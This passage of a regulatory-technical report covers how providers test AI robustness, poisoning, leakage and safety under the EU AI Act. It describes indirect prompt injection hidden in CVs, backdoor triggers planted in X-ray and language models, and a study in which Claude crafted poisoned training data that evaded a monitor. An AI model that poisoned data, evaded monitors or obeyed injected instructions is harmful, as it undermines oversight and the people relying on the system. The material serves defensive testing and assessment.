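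Other problems are closer to industrial use. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last and have up to 262,000 parameters. The tools had to check whether the prediction stayed stable when 2 to 16 sensor readings changed by 5% to 40%, and whether it moved in the right direction when readings got steadily worse. For a small network with a few meaningful inputs, a provider can realistically aim to prove properties like these.

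Verifiers can be wrong. The competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer, deducted 150 for an incorrect one, and included two sets of problems specifically to test the verifiers. A provider that relies on a proof should therefore name the tool and its version, and preferably check the result with a second tool.

Attacks and proofs are much more informative together than alone, because attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy and proofs give a lower bound. Suppose a verifier proves 610 of the 1,000 X-rays safe, an attack succeeds on 230, and the model misclassifies 60 even without an attack. The other 100 are undecided, so the true robust accuracy is between 61% and 71%.

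### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker kind of guarantee but works with much larger models. The software makes many copies of an X-ray, adds different random noise to each, and gives the answer that the model chooses most often. If one answer wins clearly, a small change to the original image can't overturn the majority. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the answer stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 size below:

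R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With only two possible answers, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and the model classifies 90% of noisy copies as "healthy", the radius R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

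The true value of p_A is unknown, so the software has to estimate it. If 900 out of 1,000 noisy copies give "healthy", the tester can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least about 0.87, which reduces the radius to about 0.56. Even if all 1,000 copies agreed, the radius would be only about 1.23.

A radius of 0.64 is also small. On an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker who changed every pixel equally could alter each by only about 0.7 of a brightness step before exceeding it. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an applicant who paints over one corner of the image. Researchers have developed variants for rotations and word replacements in text, but each covers only the kind of change it was designed for.

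The method treats the model as a black box, so the model's size affects only the computing time. But the software has to run the model a thousand times for each X-ray, and noise strong enough to give a useful radius can hide small signs of disease. The guarantee also applies only to the majority answer from those runs, so a provider that proves a radius for the smoothed version and then sells the faster original has no guarantee for its product.

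### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into the text that a language model processes. The draft standard distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker gives the instructions to the system, from indirect injection, in which the attacker places them in a document or web page that the system later reads. An applicant who hides instructions in a CV is using indirect injection.

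To test a CV-sorting tool, the provider first defines what the attacker controls and wants. Here, the applicant controls only her own CV and wants an interview. The tester then takes, say, 500 CVs that the tool rejects, adds an injection to a copy of each, and runs both versions through the tool several times. If the tool recommends an interview for 1% of the originals and 4% of the altered copies in a single run, the injection raises the rate by about three percentage points.

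The success rate also depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)ᵏ

Over 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 64%. An employer that accepts one application per person can therefore tolerate a higher success rate per attempt than one that lets people upload new versions repeatedly. If none of the 500 injections succeeds, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.6%, but only for similar injections. As with images, the tester should know the tool's defences and try to get around them.

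Tests should also include CVs from honest applicants. A filter could block every injection by rejecting any CV that mentions instructions to an AI system, but it would also reject the CV of a security expert who studies such attacks. The provider should report both the attack success rate and the share of honest CVs that the filter blocks.

Text has no accepted equivalent of the 8/255 budget, because one added sentence can change the meaning of a CV completely while a rewritten page may leave it unchanged. Providers therefore can't offer a useful general guarantee against prompt injection, which makes limiting the damage more important. If a tool only produces a score, a successful injection can get an applicant an undeserved interview. It could do much more harm if the tool can also send emails and open other applicants' files, so the tester should record what the attacker achieved as well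 as how often. Harmful use of a general-purpose model by its own users requires separate tests.

### Using the Cyber Resilience Act

The draft standard deliberately leaves out conventional cybersecurity, such as protection against attacks that use stolen passwords or unpatched servers. The Cyber Resilience Act covers much of this, and a declaration of conformity under that law can help show compliance with Article 15(5).

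Ordinary security work isn't enough to assess resistance to manipulated inputs. According to Recital 77 of the AI Act, the risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act should also consider AI-specific vulnerabilities, such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks, and relevant risks to fundamental rights. If a CV-sorting tool's declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act covers encryption and software updates but not prompt injection, the provider still has to show separately that the tool resists prompt injection. The declaration also doesn't replace tests of accuracy or of robustness to accidental faults.

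This route avoids duplicate paperwork but doesn't supply the missing pass mark, because the Cyber Resilience Act also requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity based on the risks. Some high-risk systems, such as the visa authority's X-ray software, can't use it because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, whose own legislation covers their security.

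## How can poisoning and leakage be assessed?

An attacker may poison the training data for diagnostic software, or a ready-made model that the provider builds on, before the software is finished. Attacking the finished software with altered X-rays shows little about whether this happened. The finished software can also leak information about its training data or let somebody copy the model. Article 15(5) covers all of these threats, and each needs its own tests.

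Backdoors are the hardest kind of poisoning to find. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Suppose someone puts a small white square on 200 training X-rays of tuberculosis patients and labels them healthy. The software may learn to classify as healthy anyone whose X-ray has the square. It can still score 94% on 1,000 ordinary test images, because none of them contains the square.

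Researchers therefore report two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small language models to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever the question began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The attack worked almost every time, while clean accuracy stayed at about 88%. A provider can easily measure clean accuracy, but it can measure the attack success rate only for triggers it knows.

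The methods for finding poison differ mainly in the access they need.

| Method | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance checks | Supplier records and signed files | Share of data and components with a verified origin |
| Outlier analysis | Training data | List of unusual examples |
| Influence analysis | Training data, model and a suspicious output | Examples that contributed most to the output |
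| Weight analysis | Model weights, usually with clean models for comparison | Suspicion score or candidate trigger |
| Trigger search | The model itself, or at least the ability to query it | Candidate triggers |
| Certified bounds | Control over training | Number of altered examples a prediction survives |

### Checking and screening the data

A provenance check can measure simple things, such as the share of training images with a documented source. If 97% of 100,000 X-rays have one, the other 3,000 could include all 200 poisoned images. For a downloaded model, the provider can compare the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the one the developer published. A match shows that nobody altered the file after publication, but the model could have been poisoned before then.

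Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoors in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. They consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet public datasets and third-party models, and recommend combining provenance checks with filtering and monitoring during use. Monitoring also matters because, under the draft European standard from CEN/CENELEC, data poisoning includes tampering with data that a system retrieves during use.

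Nobody can say how much poisoned data is harmless. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data. But *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* found that the share of poisoned examples mattered rather than their number.

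Outlier analysis looks for examples that differ from others with the same label. To test this, the provider can plant its own poisoned images. If a filter catches 90% of 200 planted images and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,800 clean ones, someone has to review 1,178 images, and 20 poisoned ones remain. The provider should then retrain the model on the remaining data and try the trigger, because the detection rate doesn't show whether 20 images are enough for a backdoor. A real attacker may use poison that looks different from the provider's.

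Influence analysis starts from a suspicious output and estimates how much it would change if a particular example were removed from the training data. Retraining the model 100,000 times, leaving out a different example each time, would answer this directly but take far too much compute, so testers use approximations. The method is useful for investigating an incident, but less useful before release, when nobody has triggered the backdoor and there is no suspicious output to analyse.

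Screening can miss poisoned data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude could write training examples that would pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses but leave a small model misaligned after training. Claude could practise against the monitor, and it succeeded after enough attempts. A real attacker may not be able to practise this way, and such a monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences.

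Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor once a developer adds certain clean examples. In a small image classifier, the trigger worked on 9.8% of the relevant test images before the researchers added the clean examples and on 60.5% afterwards. They found similar effects in two small language models but did not test large ones. A provider that tests each supplier's dataset separately could therefore approve every one and still train a backdoored model, so it should also test a model trained on the final mixture.

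### Searching the finished model for triggers

Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters. In the TrojAI programme it was fast and worked best on small models when clean models were available for comparison, but it was much less effective on large models. Trigger search tries to reconstruct an input that activates the backdoor. It needs much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

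*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built by Microsoft researchers that looks for backdoors in language models using only the model files. Backdoored models often memorise their poisoned training examples, so the scanner generates 510 outputs with different settings, collects recurring pieces of text and tests whether any of them changes the model's internal behaviour the way a trigger would. It doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor.

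According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 74% to 95%, and the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

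Suppose 1% of the models in a public repository have a backdoor. If a scanner misses 12% of backdoored models and never raises a false alarm, a clear result reduces the chance that a model is backdoored from 1% to about 0.12%. This calculation assumes that the attackers used backdoors like those in the test. When *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, only 1 of 512 randomly generated outputs was related to it. A scanner that relies on memorised text would have had little evidence of the trigger to use. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew what the backdoor did, searched for triggers defined by meaning. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

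Khilar tried to find backdoor triggers without running the model. The method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original model and a few clean variants, then ranks every token in the vocabulary. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then trained eight models with an extra penalty designed to hide the trigger from this method. The top-ranked token was wrong for all eight, and their backdoors still worked every time. The models in the main tests had at most 500 million parameters.

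A deployer that can only query a model has weaker tools. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed six models' outputs back to them as new inputs and found a trigger in 2.16% of iterations, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt. If iterations were independent, a tester would need about 137 of them for a 95% chance of finding a trigger. But the method raised 2 false alarms in 1,185 iterations on clean models, so 137 iterations would wrongly flag a clean model about 21% of the time. Both false alarms came from the same model, so the risk probably varies a lot between models.

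Some false alarms may point to real problems. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, shortcuts that a model learns without any attacker, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut, so a provider shouldn't dismiss a working trigger just because nobody planted it.

A provider that finds a backdoor may be unable to remove it. In one of Khilar's experiments, a round of further training on clean data left the average attack success rate at 99%. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, so the safest response is usually to replace the model.

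### Certified bounds

A provider that controls training can sometimes prove that a limited number of poisoned examples did not decide a prediction. One method divides the training data into, say, 250 groups by record number and trains a separate model on each. The models then vote on every new X-ray. Altering one record affects only one group, so it can change only one vote.

If 170 models vote "healthy" and 80 vote "tuberculosis", an attacker would have to switch 45 votes to create a tie, so the result survives any 44 altered records. The software can calculate this margin for each X-ray it receives, including one with a hidden trigger, and send cases with a small margin to a radiologist. The metric is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and would still classify correctly if a stated number of records were altered.

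Each model learns from only 1/250 of the data, which lowers accuracy. In 2021 Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against only nine images inserted into a training set of 50,000. The provider has to assume a maximum number of poisoned records, and can't use the method on a model that someone else trained.

### Measuring leakage

CEN/CENELEC define a confidentiality attack as one that extracts, infers or reconstructs sensitive information about training data, model parameters or a system's proprietary behaviour, including its hidden instructions. The simplest version is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If all the training images came from a tuberculosis clinic, an attacker who confirms that a person's image was included learns that the person was a patient there.

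To test for leakage, the provider uses the model's outputs to try to tell records used in training from similar records that weren't. This can work because a model's predictions are often more confident on its training examples. For a model trained on X-rays, both groups of records should come from the same hospitals and years, or the test may only detect a difference between X-ray machines.

Here are two invented attacks on 10,000 people in the training data (members) and 10,000 others.

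| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged (true positives) | 5,500 | 100 |
| Non-members flagged (false positives) | 4,500 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 50.5% |
| Share of flagged people who are members | 55% | 91% |

Attack B identifies 100 patients with near certainty, while attack A identifies nobody reliably. But if the tester reports only accuracy, attack B looks hardly better than guessing. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2022 that testers should report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. Attack B's true-positive rate is 1% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

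Reconstruction goes further and recovers the content of training records. A provider can test a language model for this by planting secrets in the training data, such as random nine-digit patient numbers, and checking how highly the model ranks each one among the billion possibilities. If a planted number ranks first, the model has almost certainly memorised it, and real patient numbers that appear equally often in the data may also have been memorised.

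In model extraction, the attacker sends many inputs to a system and uses the answers to train a copy. The metrics are how often the copy agrees with the original on new inputs and how many queries the attack took. For example, the provider might find that a copy agrees on 80% of X-rays after 10,000 queries and 95% after 100,000. The provider can then estimate what a copy would cost a competitor and whether a limit on queries would help. Simple models can be much easier to copy. If a logistic regression with 20 inputs returns exact probabilities, 21 suitable queries are enough to calculate all its weights.

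### What differential privacy guarantees

Tests can only reveal leaks that the tester's attacks can find. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about the training method that also covers attacks nobody has invented yet. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outcomes, it requires:

P(outcome in S when training on D) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome in S when training on D′) + δ

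The smaller the privacy parameter ε, the less one record can affect the result. δ allows for a small probability that the guarantee fails. If S contains all the outcomes that lead an attacker to call someone a member, the definition becomes a limit on membership inference:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate can't exceed 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%. The limit rises quickly as ε increases.

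| ε (with δ = 0) | Highest possible true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 14.8% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

For ε = 8, the formula gives more than 100%, so the table uses a related limit, obtained by applying the definition to the people the attacker doesn't flag. Known attacks usually fall far short of these limits, and a model with ε = 8 may leak very little in practice. But showing that would take a test, because the guarantee itself rules out almost nothing.

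Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how much each example can change the model in a training step, then adding random noise. The provider has to state what counts as one record. For example, if every patient contributes four X-rays and ε is 1 per image, ε is 4 per patient, and the limit on the true-positive rate rises from 0.27% to about 5.5%.

Noise also reduces accuracy. In 2022 De and colleagues reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 and no additional training data, whereas ordinary training of a similar network gives about 95%. Starting from a model trained on public images reduces the accuracy loss, but the guarantee doesn't cover those images. Small groups often lose more accuracy than the average, so a provider should check the effect on them before choosing ε.

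An auditor can use a membership test to check a claimed guarantee. If a provider claims ε = 1 but attack B flags members ten times as often as non-members, the claim is false, because ε must be at least about 1.5 even after allowing for sampling error. A failed attack doesn't prove the claim. To prove it, the auditor has to examine the training code and confirm that the provider used it.

### Can a test rule out a backdoor?

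There is no comparable way to show that a finished model has no backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish certain backdoored models from models without a backdoor, even with access to all the weights. The networks in that proof had only two layers.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to a large class of deeper networks. Its backdoored and honest models follow almost the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help a tester tell them apart. If the distance between the two distributions were 0.01, for example, the best test would be right only 50.5% of the time on an equal mix of backdoored and honest models. The backdoor gives its owner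 very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical, instead of one fixed trigger phrase.

Both proofs assume that the attacker constructs the model. Khilar summarises an argument by Kaneko that poisoned data can't install such a backdoor. The model has to learn to recognise the trigger from examples, and if it can do so, a tester with access to the weights can in principle reconstruct the trigger. However, the argument doesn't provide a test that is practical to run. The attacker who defeated Khilar's own method also controlled the training process, which someone who only adds poisoned images to a dataset does not. The impossibility results are therefore a serious problem for a provider that downloads a model, but much less so for one that trains its own.

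The contrast with leakage is also only partial. Differential privacy limits leakage of training data but doesn't prevent model extraction, and a deployer can't verify it from the finished model alone. It also gives some protection against poisoning when few records are poisoned. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, ten poisoned records can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e¹, or about 2.7. With 250 records, that limit rises to about 70 billion, which is too high to give any useful protection.

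A provider that trains its own model can declare ε and δ for its training data, and perhaps a certified accuracy for a stated number of poisoned records. For a downloaded model, it can report the model's origin, the scanners it used and how many known backdoors they detected. It shouldn't declare that the model has no backdoor, because no test result could support that.

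## How can the safety of a system with a learned model be assessed?

A car that brakes automatically for pedestrians can be dangerous even if its model almost never makes a mistake. Suppose the model analyses 30 camera images a second and wrongly detects a pedestrian in only one image in a million. At 50 km/h, that happens about every 460 km. If each mistake triggered an emergency stop, 100,000 cars that each drive 10,000 km a year would together make about 2.2 million needless stops a year. If one in 1,000 of these stops led to a rear-end collision, automatic braking would cause about 2,200 collisions a year.

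The manufacturer could prevent most of these stops without improving the model, for example by braking only when a radar also detects an obstacle. Safety therefore depends on the whole car, and on who uses it and where, so a model that is good enough for one vehicle could be far too unreliable for another. Suppose pedestrians step in front of a car 100 times per million kilometres, and drivers brake in time in 99 of these cases. If the automatic brake fails in one in 100 of the remaining cases, there is one collision per 100 million kilometres. A driverless shuttle on the same streets has no driver to deal with the other 99 cases, so to be equally safe, its automatic brake could fail in at most one case in 10,000.

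The performance target for a model should therefore come from the system's safety objectives. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives minimum targets this way for the object detector in an aircraft emergency braking system. Engineers can also work in the opposite direction, from the model to the system. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) traces how a fault in a model leads to an erroneous state and then to a system failure, unless a later processing step catches the error.

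### Objectives from Article 9

Article 9 requires providers to identify, estimate and reduce risks, then judge the risk that remains. Cars fall under Section B of Annex I, so the article affects them only through vehicle legislation, but the steps are the same for a surgical robot or a lift. The following example shows how the steps could apply to the automatic brake, using invented limits.

| Step | Objective | Evidence |
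|---|---|---|
| Identify | The list covers every foreseeable way in which braking, or failing to brake, could injure someone | Hazard analysis checked against accident records |
| Estimate | Each hazard has an estimated frequency and severity | Traffic and accident data |
| Reduce | The brake misses at most 1 in 100 pedestrians and makes at most one false stop per million kilometres | Tests of the complete car |
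| Judge | The expected injuries from all hazards together stay below a limit set in advance | Test results combined with traffic data |

The estimate has to include foreseeable misuse. Drivers may pay less attention once they trust the brake. If they react in time in only 95 of the 100 cases instead of 99, the brake has to handle five cases instead of one, and collisions rise fivefold even though the technology hasn't changed.

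### Hazard analysis and operating conditions

Engineers usually start a hazard analysis by asking what would happen if a function acted when it shouldn't, failed to act, or acted too late or too weakly. For each outcome, they consider how serious the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still prevent an accident.

A car can miss a pedestrian even when none of its parts is broken. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), the car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hardware and systematic faults. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, for example when a camera works as designed but low sun blinds it. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI, and engineers use it together with the other two.

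For a learned model, the hazard analysis should also determine what goes into the data. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces the ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, sets out four questions. Does the data include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis? Does the test data cover the reasonable variations of each? Is there enough of it, and is it diverse enough? Do the results stay stable when the input varies in ways a person would consider unimportant? If the analysis identifies children running out from behind parked cars as a hazard, a test set without such scenes fails the first question, however accurate the model is.

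The provider also has to define the operating conditions, such as daylight and speeds of up to 50 km/h. Narrow conditions make a safety claim easier to support, but they make the product less useful and the system's behaviour at their limits more important. If the brake works only in daylight, the tester has to check that it detects dusk and that drivers know when it has switched itself off.

### Monitors and fallback

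A runtime monitor checks the system during use and triggers a fallback when something looks wrong. It can check the model's input for problems, such as images unlike those in the training data. It can also compare the output with a safe limit, or use internal signals such as the model's confidence. All of these checks can fail, since a model may be confident but wrong, and a monitor may not detect a gap in the training data.

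TR 5469 warns that a system with a very strict output limit may behave just like the limiter, which removes the benefit of using AI. The fallback also has to start early enough to work. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres during a half-second delay in the monitor.

The right fallback depends on the system. The automatic brake can switch itself off and warn the driver, who is still driving, whereas a driverless shuttle has to stop somewhere safe. A provider should report the share of dangerous model errors that the monitor catches, the number of false alarms, the reaction time and how often the function is unavailable. Unavailability matters because a brake that switches itself off on half of all rainy days may cause few accidents, but it can't prevent any while it is off.

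### How many failure-free trials are enough?

If a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. To support a claim that the shuttle fails in at most one encounter in 10,000, the tester therefore needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 encounters, and two raise it to about 63,000. The tester should set the number of encounters in advance, because adding more after every failure gives a bad system extra chances to pass.

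Good systems can also fail this test. A shuttle with a true failure rate of one in 100,000 encounters, ten times better than the target, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000. The encounters also have to be representative and independent, so several images of the same pedestrian don't count as separate trials.

Road tests alone are impractical for assessing the risk of very rare events. Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were as safe as American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a major software update during that time could make the earlier miles irrelevant.

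Splitting a safety claim between a model and a monitor can still require a lot of testing. If the model misses one pedestrian in 100 and the monitor catches 99% of those misses, the combination fails once in 10,000 encounters. To show that the monitor misses at most 1%, the tester needs about 300 trials in which the model fails and the monitor catches every failure. Collecting these cases takes about 30,000 encounters. The tester can save time by causing failures artificially, but then has to show that the monitor also catches failures that occur on the road.

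### What simulation can and cannot add

A simulator can create thousands of dangerous encounters without endangering anyone. It also provides the correct answer for each scene, and it lets the tester introduce several faults at once or repeat a test exactly after an update.

Simulation is most useful for rare conditions that contribute a lot of risk. Suppose the shuttle fails in one in 100 encounters on rainy nights and in one in 100,000 otherwise. If rainy nights account for one encounter in 1,000, the overall failure rate is about 2 in 100,000, and half of the failures happen on rainy nights. A few thousand simulated encounters are enough to estimate the failure rate on those nights fairly well.

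The simulator can't establish how common these encounters are. If they account for one encounter in 200, the overall failure rate is about 6 in 100,000. It also can't reproduce effects that its developers left out, such as an unusual reflection on a wet road. A million simulated encounters without a failure show only that the shuttle fails at most three times in a million under simulated conditions.

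The simulator therefore needs its own assessment. TR 5469 recommends checking whether it suits the purpose, can reveal faults, works correctly and matches reality closely enough. For example, the tester could repeat 200 simulated scenarios on a test track and compare the stopping distances. Track tests also show the effects of hardware delays, which are difficult to simulate, and road tests can reveal hazards that nobody thought of.

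### A short assurance case

An assurance case connects all this evidence to a safety claim through a structured argument. Engineers often draw it with the goal structuring notation that Heidemann and colleagues used, but words are enough for a short one. The overall claim for the automatic brake could be that, in daylight and at up to 50 km/h, its remaining risks stay within the limits that the provider set in advance. Five narrower claims support it, again with invented results:

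1. The hazard analysis includes all foreseeable hazards. Engineers from outside the project reviewed it and compared it with accident records.
2. The brake misses at most 1 in 100 pedestrians when the driver doesn't react. It failed once in 600 staged encounters with dummies, which gives an upper bound of about 0.8%.
3. It makes at most one false stop per million kilometres. It made one in 5 million kilometres of varied driving, which gives an upper bound of about 0.95 per million.
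4. Outside its operating conditions, it switches itself off and the driver notices. Fault injection and a user study support this.
5. The provider will notice if performance declines. Cars report emergency stops and collisions, and a named engineer can order the function to be disabled.

A reviewer can see from the argument where to object. The second claim assumes that the dummies resemble real pedestrians, including children, wheelchair users and people carrying large boxes. If the tests left out any of these groups, the 600 encounters provide little evidence about that group's safety. Statistical confidence also falls when claims are combined. If two claims each have 95% confidence, the confidence that both are true could be as low as 90%.

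The provider writes the case and has an interest in a favourable conclusion, so a reviewer should look for missing hazards as well as check the evidence. A provider who writes the argument early is less likely to build it around whatever test results are available. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), in the ISO/PAS 8800 life cycle the argument is constructed and the safety requirements are defined before model development begins.

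In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a safety case for the machine-learning component of a similar function, a pedestrian emergency brake. A safety case for a component does not establish that the whole vehicle is safe. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into targets for the AI component. According to the paper, they have not done so for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves under certain conditions but may ask the driver to take over.

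### From written specifications to data

Classical functional safety relies on a written specification. If the specification requires a machine to stop when a gate opens, a tester can trace that requirement to particular lines of code and check them. Standards such as IEC 61508 set numerical failure targets mainly for random hardware failures. For software, they prescribe careful development methods, because a programming error recurs whenever the same conditions do, rather than at random.

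A learned model's mistakes also recur under the same conditions, but there is no complete specification to trace them to. Nobody can write down which combinations of pixels make up a pedestrian, so the training data takes the specification's place. Engineers also can't repair one behaviour in isolation. Adding pictures of cyclists to the training data to fix one hazard may make the model worse at recognising wheelchair users. Statistical tests, monitors and evidence about the data therefore have to provide much of the assurance that code reviews provide for ordinary software.

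The draft European standard for Article 9, prEN 18228, deals with this by focusing on risk. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a free preview of the May 2026 draft, shows a process that resembles the one for medical devices and borrows some terms from that field's standard. The provider sets criteria for acceptable risk, analyses hazards, tests the system, introduces controls, and evaluates each remaining risk. It then evaluates the remaining risks together, because each can be acceptable while their total is not. The provider also has to keep collecting information after the product goes on sale.

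The draft covers health and safety, as classical functional safety does, but also fundamental rights. An annex discusses how to set criteria for interference with these rights. For all risks, CEN-CENELEC require "objective criteria" for acceptability but specify no acceptable levels. A provider that follows the standard would therefore have to justify its limit of one missed pedestrian in 100, but could not determine from the standard whether an authority will accept it.

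The international ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is narrower and more technical. It builds on TR 5469 and will supplement existing functional safety standards, which do not comprehensively address AI, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems*. The series covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions. For the automatic brake, these could be the pedestrian detector, a conventional radar check and a program that generates test scenarios.

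TR 5469 suggests how the series may treat different technologies. Class I covers AI that existing safety standards can handle. Class II needs additional methods, such as the data checks and monitors described above. For Class III, no known set of methods reduced the risk sufficiently when the report came out in 2024. Deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III, so a provider may be unable to use its preferred model for a safety function. This classification would still give the provider a clearer answer than prEN 18228 does.

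The series isn't finished. Comments on the committee draft of the part with examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. As an international specification, that part wouldn't by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### Why machinery left the direct regime

These methods matter most for products such as factory robots and forklifts, but the 2026 Omnibus took machinery out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk regime. The Commission must now add corresponding rules to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These acts must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. In the meantime, manufacturers can follow standards cited under the AI Act to gain a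 presumption of conformity with the Machinery Regulation's requirements on high-risk AI.

Trade unions object that this puts workers at risk. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague, with no record to show why. They argue that the Act already had ways to avoid duplication, that nobody knows how completely its safeguards will carry over, and that standards can't create protections missing from the law. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, sees a longer trend, pointing out that the 2023 Machinery Regulation reduced the categories of machinery that need an outside assessment from 25 to six.

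AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* adds that machinery law wasn't designed for risks to fundamental rights, such as those from AI that sets the pace of work. This objection is probably too broad. The exemption concerns systems that are high-risk because of product law, and AI that allocates tasks or monitors workers can still be high-risk under Annex III.

Industry argues that companies faced two overlapping sets of rules. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) says that manufacturers will avoid a double conformity assessment, saving a typical smaller company up to €600,000 in the first year. VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, had insisted on the move during the negotiations, although it preferred the original rules to a complicated halfway solution. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, describes the aim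 as reorganising the obligations rather than eliminating them.

The saving is doubtful because the original Act already let manufacturers check the AI requirements as part of the product's own assessment. Companies may still have had to produce some documents twice and follow two sets of guidance. But if the delegated acts provide the same level of protection, manufacturers will have to do most of the same tests, so a very large saving would suggest that the acts had left out some requirements.

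The unions' fear of a two-year gap also needs qualification, because the AI Act's requirements for other products in Annex I don't start until 2 August 2028 either. Machinery will fall behind only if the delegated acts are late, in which case the requirements will start for lifts but not for forklifts. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires machines with "self-evolving" behaviour to record data about safety-related decisions. It is unclear whether this includes a model that stops learning before sale. Even if it does, the records are for authorities checking conformity, so the forklift driver's safety representative might still be unable to find out why the brake failed.

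## How are general-purpose models assessed?

Engineers can work out an acceptable failure rate for a pedestrian detector because it performs a single task. The developer of a large language model can't know every task in advance, since one company may use the model to sort CVs and another to write software. The AI Act therefore sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. A company that builds a CV-sorting tool on such a model still has to test the tool under Articles 8 to 15.

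### Documentation and evaluation

Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider must keep technical documentation that covers training, testing and evaluation results, and provide it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and meet their own obligations. Models with a free and open-source licence and public weights are exempt from both duties, unless they pose systemic risk.

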